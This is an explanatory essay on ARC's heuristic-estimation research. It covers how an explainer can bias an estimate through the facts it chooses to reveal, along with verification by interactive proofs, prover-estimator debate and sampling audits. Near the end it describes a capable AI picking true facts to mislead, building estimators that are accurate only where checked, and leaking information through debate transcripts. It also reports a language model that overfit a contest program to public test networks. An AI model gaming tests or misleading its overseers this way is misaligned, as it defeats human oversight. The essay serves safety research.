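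The earlier example with three numbers, A, B and C, each +1 or −1, works the same way. If A = 1 and B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, but a proof that A = 1 moves the estimate of the sum from 0 to +1, because the estimate combines that fact with a guess of 0 for each of B and C. In a formal proof, the same fact would establish that the sum is at least −1, which is true, and any further facts could only narrow the range.

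The harm comes from how the explainer chose the fact, since someone who wants to mislead picks A every time. If the explainer had picked one of the three numbers at random, the estimate would have been exactly right two times out of three, and the average error would have fallen from 1 to 2/3.

Several remedies fail, according to an appendix to the 2022 paper. One is to wait for more arguments, but the estimate may never settle. Consider an infinite sum of the terms 1/x^(2/3) for x = 1, 2, 3, ..., each with a plus or minus sign that looks like a coin toss. Such a sum almost always converges to a finite value, typically about 2 away from zero. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms to minus infinity. Revealing the positive terms among roughly the first 300,000 therefore raises the estimate to 100, and then revealing the negative terms among the first 2.4 million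 lowers it to −100. Someone who chooses which terms to reveal can keep reversing the estimate in this way indefinitely.

Finite sums have a milder form of the problem. If 10,000 terms are each +0.01 or −0.01 at random, their total is usually between −2 and 2. The positive terms alone add up to about 50, so if an estimator is given those first, its estimate stays far too high until it has been given a large share of the negative ones.

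Another remedy is to let two opponents take turns revealing one term at a time, one arguing for a high value and the other for a low one. The resulting estimate can still be biased. Suppose that each plus or minus sign in the infinite sum becomes a factor of +2 with probability 1/3 or −1 with probability 2/3, which still averages zero. The negative terms are more common, so the low side can use terms from earlier in the sum, where 1/x^(2/3) is larger. This doesn't fully make up for the factor of 2, so even if the low side argues perfectly, the high side moves the estimate about 26% more per turn. After a million turns each, the estimate is around 59, though the true sum is usually within about 5 of zero.

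Bounding the quantity being estimated doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the estimator must estimate the original infinite sum, with any value above 1 counted as 1 and any value below −1 counted as −1. Once someone has revealed terms that total 100, the estimator should be almost certain that the unseen terms won't cancel them, since the total of the unseen terms has a standard deviation of only about 1.9, so it returns nearly 1. After enough negative terms are revealed, it returns nearly −1. The two sides can keep moving the estimate back and forth forever, whatever the true value.

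### Arguments that withstand any reply

In these examples, whoever argues last wins. The standard that Christiano and colleagues proposed for estimators, based on arguments that experts already find convincing, would rule this out. If μ is the expected answer, there should be an argument π that keeps the estimate near μ whatever anyone adds:

there is a π such that G(X; Π) ≈ μ for every set Π that contains π.

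This standard is stricter than soundness, which only requires a true statement to recover after each attack. An argument that proves the values of A, B and C meets the standard for their sum, but no finite argument meets it for the infinite sum. A complete calculation of a finite quantity always meets the standard, so the standard is only useful if a much shorter argument also meets it.

The authors think such failures are limited to "poorly behaved" quantities, though they have no definition of the term. They write that if a subtler kind of selection could keep estimates of ordinary quantities from settling, it would call the whole project into question.

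A network's failure rate is an average over 2ⁿ inputs, so revealing the output for one input changes a deductive estimate of that rate by at most 1/2ⁿ. A developer who picks a million flattering tests out of 2³⁰⁰ possible inputs can hardly move the estimate, but could completely mislead anyone who treated the tests as a random sample. The 2022 paper makes the general point that inductive estimates, unlike deductive ones, depend on how someone chose the cases. However, a fact about the network's structure can move a deductive estimate much further than a single test can, as in the example with 500 covariances, so a developer could still bias the estimate by choosing which structural facts to present.

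The verifier in the computational no-coincidence conjecture would also offer partial protection, because for 99% of random circuits, no advice could make it accept. But a dishonest adviser who also chose the circuit could pick one from the remaining 1%.

One could also limit the length of the replies. Let π⁻ be an argument against a true statement φ. Christiano and colleagues suggest that there should always be a reply π⁺ such that

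|π⁺| − log G(φ; π⁻, π⁺) < |φ| + |π⁻| + δ,

where the bars denote length and δ is a constant. Roughly, a reply that makes φ plausible again should never have to be much longer than the statement and the objection together. The authors doubt that this fully handles misleading selection. Even if it did, someone would still have to find the reply.

Knowing the arguer's motive can improve an estimate. Suppose X is the sum of 1,000 numbers, each +1 or −1, and an arguer who has seen them all may reveal up to 100. The arguer wants X to look large but reveals only 60, all of them +1. Presumably there were no more to reveal, so the other 940 are −1 and the sum is −880. An estimator that looked only at the 60 revealed numbers would return +60. Heuristic estimators, as the paper defines them, can't arrive at −880 because they make no assumptions about where arguments come from. The paper concludes that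 a robust estimate has to account for how the arguments were selected.

### ARC's case for unverified advice

ARC argues in a note at the end of *Competing with sampling* that advice doesn't need to be verifiable, at least when the explainer watches training. One reason is that the "train and explain" conjecture already includes a guarantee of accuracy. If an explaining algorithm's advice leads to accurate estimates, on average over the randomness of training, nobody has to check each piece of advice separately.

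Some useful advice is true but has no short justification. Suppose a training algorithm tries random weights until it finds some whose average output is extreme by chance. An explainer with access to the search can report that the average is extreme, but no structure in the weights explains why, so the estimator can only take the report on trust.

For example, suppose the weights take up 20 bits, and each of the roughly million settings gives an unrelated random function that maps 2²⁰ possible inputs to 0 or 1. A typical function returns 1 on 50% of its inputs, give or take 0.05 percentage points, and the most extreme one is off by about 0.24 points. A mechanistic estimator that uses only the fact that the function looks random will estimate 50%, so its error on the most extreme function will be about 0.24 points. Sampling reaches the same accuracy with about 42,000 runs and keeps improving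 with more. To match sampling as it improves, the estimator has to run the function on most of the inputs.

ARC says a version of the principle that required verifiable advice would have to allow more time, with the limit rising from O(Time(M_θ)/ε²) to

O(|θ| · Time(M_θ)/ε²).

In the example, |θ| is 20, so the 42,000 runs would become 840,000. That would cover about 80% of the inputs, enough to remove most of the error caused by selecting the weights. But for a model with a trillion weights, the extra factor would be at least a trillion. ARC likes this version less, partly because it doesn't expect the extra time to be practical.

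ARC takes the same view of the original principle, in which the advice can come from anywhere. It is willing to let the advice include the claim that an all-knowing oracle picked the worst possible weights, if that is what happened. This makes sense for a conjecture that good advice exists, but it doesn't help a sceptic judge whether a given piece of advice is good. The guarantee in "train and explain" covers only the advice that a particular explaining algorithm produces from a real training run.

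### What has to be trusted instead

A sceptic who relies on that guarantee has to trust the explaining algorithm, the record of training and the estimator.

Under the conjecture, each training algorithm has a suitable explainer, so a different training algorithm may need a different explainer. Suppose a company trains 1,000 models and releases the one that looks safest in tests. That choice is part of the procedure that selected the weights. An explainer given only the record of the winning run would have no information about the choice, even if the record were completely accurate.

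Someone with enough computing power could check the record by repeating the training from the same seed and comparing the final weights. They could also repeat the explainer's work to reproduce the advice instead of trusting the original copy. This requires exactly reproducible training and takes about as much computation as the original work. A government or a rival company might be able to do this, but most users couldn't.

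The estimator is the easiest of the three to check. It could be a fairly short program that many people examine, and the same program could serve for many networks. Researchers can also prove theorems about it, so formal proof could establish that the method works even if proving anything about an individual network is too hard. So far, ARC has proved such a theorem for its method, but only for wide networks with random weights.

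In its 2026 overview, ARC says it hopes to watch a model's training so that whatever the model learns also goes into the advice. If the model's plan depends on a chemical that makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer, the estimator should have the information about the ozone layer too, even if no person does. ARC calls such an overseer "epistemically competitive." Recovering all this knowledge from the finished weights may be impossible because of obfuscation.

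Some people ask whether this amounts to training a second model that is known to be honest. Mike Winer, who wrote the overview, considers that description "very loosely correct". If so, the argument that the second model is honest has to rest on how its makers built it, because nobody will be able to read it. Winer informally describes mechanistic estimation as breaking a large, frightening object into simple pieces that can't conspire. The pieces may then be harmless, but an explainer can still mislead by choosing which relations among them to report, as with the 500 positive covariances, which are each simple and correct but together give the wrong answer.

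### Checking answers with random questions

Some assertions take much less computation to check than to work out. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes about a billion multiplications by the usual method. If an untrusted helper supplies the product, we can pick a random list of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiply it by the second table and then the first, and compare the result with the helper's product multiplied by the same list. Each check takes about three million multiplications and catches a wrong answer at least half the time. Twenty independent checks take 60 million, and a wrong answer passes all of them less than once in a million. An explainer could therefore supply covariances that come from multiplying tables, and the estimator could confirm them this way.

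In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power asks a powerful prover a series of random questions and almost always catches the prover if it lies. Interactive proofs exist for the exact number of inputs on which a circuit outputs 1, so even a prover we distrust could in principle convince us of a network's exact failure rate.

Christiano and colleagues note that interactive proofs can verify statements whose ordinary proofs are exponentially long, but the prover then has to do an exponential amount of computation. No prover could do that much computation for a network with 300 input bits. Christiano and colleagues describe a heuristic estimator as a kind of interactive proof with very weak guarantees, and hope it will work with provers of realistic power.

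Interactive proofs may be more useful for checking computations that someone has actually run. Computer scientists have designed protocols that let a weak computer confirm that an untrusted server ran a program correctly. In principle, a developer could use one to show that a training run and its explainer ran as described, so a sceptic would not have to repeat them. The proof would not show whether the explainer was the right one to use.

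### Bringing in a rival

In AI debate, a second AI system supplies the considerations the first leaves out. One debater breaks a difficult claim into simpler claims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and they continue until a person can judge the single step that remains. For the sum of 1,000 products, an opponent could list the 500 negative covariances. This works if the opponent can find them and has enough turns, but the example with factors of +2 and −1 shows that equal turns don't guarantee a fair result.

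Sometimes the opponent knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, can run a fast test which shows that the number isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of her ten claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that quickly, so he has to guess. Alice, who doesn't need to know the factors either, divides the range he picks into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. Within a few rounds, Bob is almost certainly disputing a true claim.

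Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change the rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* so that Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, still breaks the claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Her reward is proportional to the size of the error, and she loses if she gets the direction wrong. The debate continues with the part she picked, and a human judgement decides the last round.

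In the prime number example, Bob can give each range a one in ten chance of being the bad one. Alice doesn't know which range it is either, so she can't profit much from his uncertainty. The main theorem shows that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with somewhat more computing power who keeps her average winnings close to what she earns by answering correctly. Bob's probabilities can be wrong as long as Alice can't tell where the errors are.

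An honest Alice is certain to come out ahead only if she knows the answer to every part of her argument and the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each part with probability at most ε, in any combination, changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the conclusion that most of them do has ρ = 4, because overturning it requires reversing a quarter of the favourable studies. An argument with 100 parts that must all be true has ρ = 100, because changing one part at random is enough to overturn it.

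If an argument isn't stable, Bob can defeat it even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail. Stability affects whether the method is useful, but even without it, an honest Bob can still win on average against false arguments.

The method can also need a lot of computation. The bound on Bob's work grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts at each step. This factor is about 33,000 for five parts and a billion for ten. Alice's guaranteed winnings shrink with each round, to 1/ρ^(d+1) after d rounds. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is 1/4,096, so Bob has to be precise enough for such a small amount to matter.

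Instability is a serious problem for claims about rare failures. To argue that a network with 300 input bits never misbehaves, Alice can repeatedly divide the possible inputs in half until a single input remains after 300 rounds. Both halves have to be safe at every step, so ρ = 2, and the theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of only 1/2³⁰¹. Debate is better suited to conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence, where no single piece is decisive. An explanation of the network might provide an argument of that kind, but someone would have to find the explanation first.

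The guarantee for Bob is also an average over questions, so Alice may win with a false argument on some of them. The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version lists them as authors.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the separate concern that a debater could follow the rules and answer honestly while using the transcript to disclose information it shouldn't. Advice for a large network would leave even more room for this, since it could be as long as the network and no person would read it.

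### What sampling can audit

Sampling is the simplest check on an estimate because it requires no trust in the explainer, but it only catches errors large enough to show up in the samples. If an estimator puts a network's failure rate at 10⁻¹⁸ and the network fails once in a million random runs, the estimate is almost certainly wrong. If there are no failures in a million runs, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three in a million. If the true rate were one in a billion, a dishonest explainer could report 10⁻¹⁸, a billion times too low, and still pass the audit 99.9% of the time.

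Auditors can also test parts of the argument, such as the frequency of each condition in ARC's three-condition detector. But they can't test the independence of the conditions this way, because even two of them should coincide only once in a trillion runs.

The auditor can also test the estimator on many questions whose answers are easy to sample. The auditor has to choose these questions at random after receiving the advice, or the explainer could include the answers in it. The matching sampling principle uses a random context for the same reason. If the estimates are accurate for 1,000 random questions, they are probably accurate for most others. But if the estimator goes wrong on one question in a billion, the audit has only a one in a million chance of including such a question.

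Relying on such a track record also means assuming that an estimator's behaviour in untested cases resembles its behaviour in tested ones. For example, we might trust an estimator at a failure rate of one in a trillion because it has been accurate for every rate above one in a million. ARC's rule is never to assume this resemblance "for any object", which includes estimators. The assumption may be reasonable for a short program that people wrote and understand, but it is much less so for an estimator produced by a long search for good scores.

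### When an AI writes the advice or the estimator

The White-Box Estimation Challenge has already tested some of these precautions. AIcrowd scores each program against averages from a large random sample and uses a private seed to generate new networks for the final ranking. The rules forbid programs from reading such seeds or altering the software that counts their operations.

ARC warned contestants that the operation counter was "definitely hackable", for instance by changing the counts in memory. In Phase 1, contestants could do some calculations outside the counting software, though this used up part of their budget. For Phase 2, AIcrowd banned this and limited uncounted work to 0.4 seconds per network.

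One contestant, who left almost all the research to language models, noticed during the warm-up round that the score had suddenly improved. A second model, asked to check the work, found that the first had fitted the program to the public test networks. The contestant then prohibited this. Later, a model's analysis scripts turned out to contain an ordinary statistical mistake, which had reversed the conclusion about at least one idea. The original measurements were still available, so the result could be corrected.

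New test networks are a good defence against this sort of cheating when sampling gives a reliable answer to compare with, but it can't do that for a failure that happens once in a trillion runs. A capable AI system could design an estimator that is accurate wherever people can check it and too optimistic elsewhere, either deliberately or by keeping whatever scored well. ARC distrusts ordinary tests of AI systems because of the same problem.

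Advice from a capable AI has a similar weakness, because the AI can run the estimator itself, try many sets of true facts, and keep the set that gives its intended answer. The more facts it can choose from, the more room it has to mislead. A compressed description is harder to abuse because it has to reproduce every weight, but the AI can still leave out one piece of structure. Bare assertions from an untrusted AI are very weak evidence unless we can repeat the process that produced them.

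In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano nevertheless writes that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, and advertises for someone to lead that effort. He worries that AI systems' conceptual research may remain "slop" optimized for short-term performance, and that people may not understand AI solutions quickly enough to trust them. For the contest's algorithmic prizes, ARC welcomes code that language models have written if people can decipher it, but is less interested in opaque code that the models have optimized.

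Reading the code is one way to avoid trusting its author. Another is to ask the AI for a formal proof that its estimator is accurate, on average, for a stated training procedure and explainer. Lean could check such a proof regardless of who wrote it. The accuracy and time limits in "train and explain" are already precise enough to state as a theorem, and only the word "mechanistic" lacks a definition. But nobody yet has an estimator and an explainer for fully trained networks good enough to make such a proof worth attempting.
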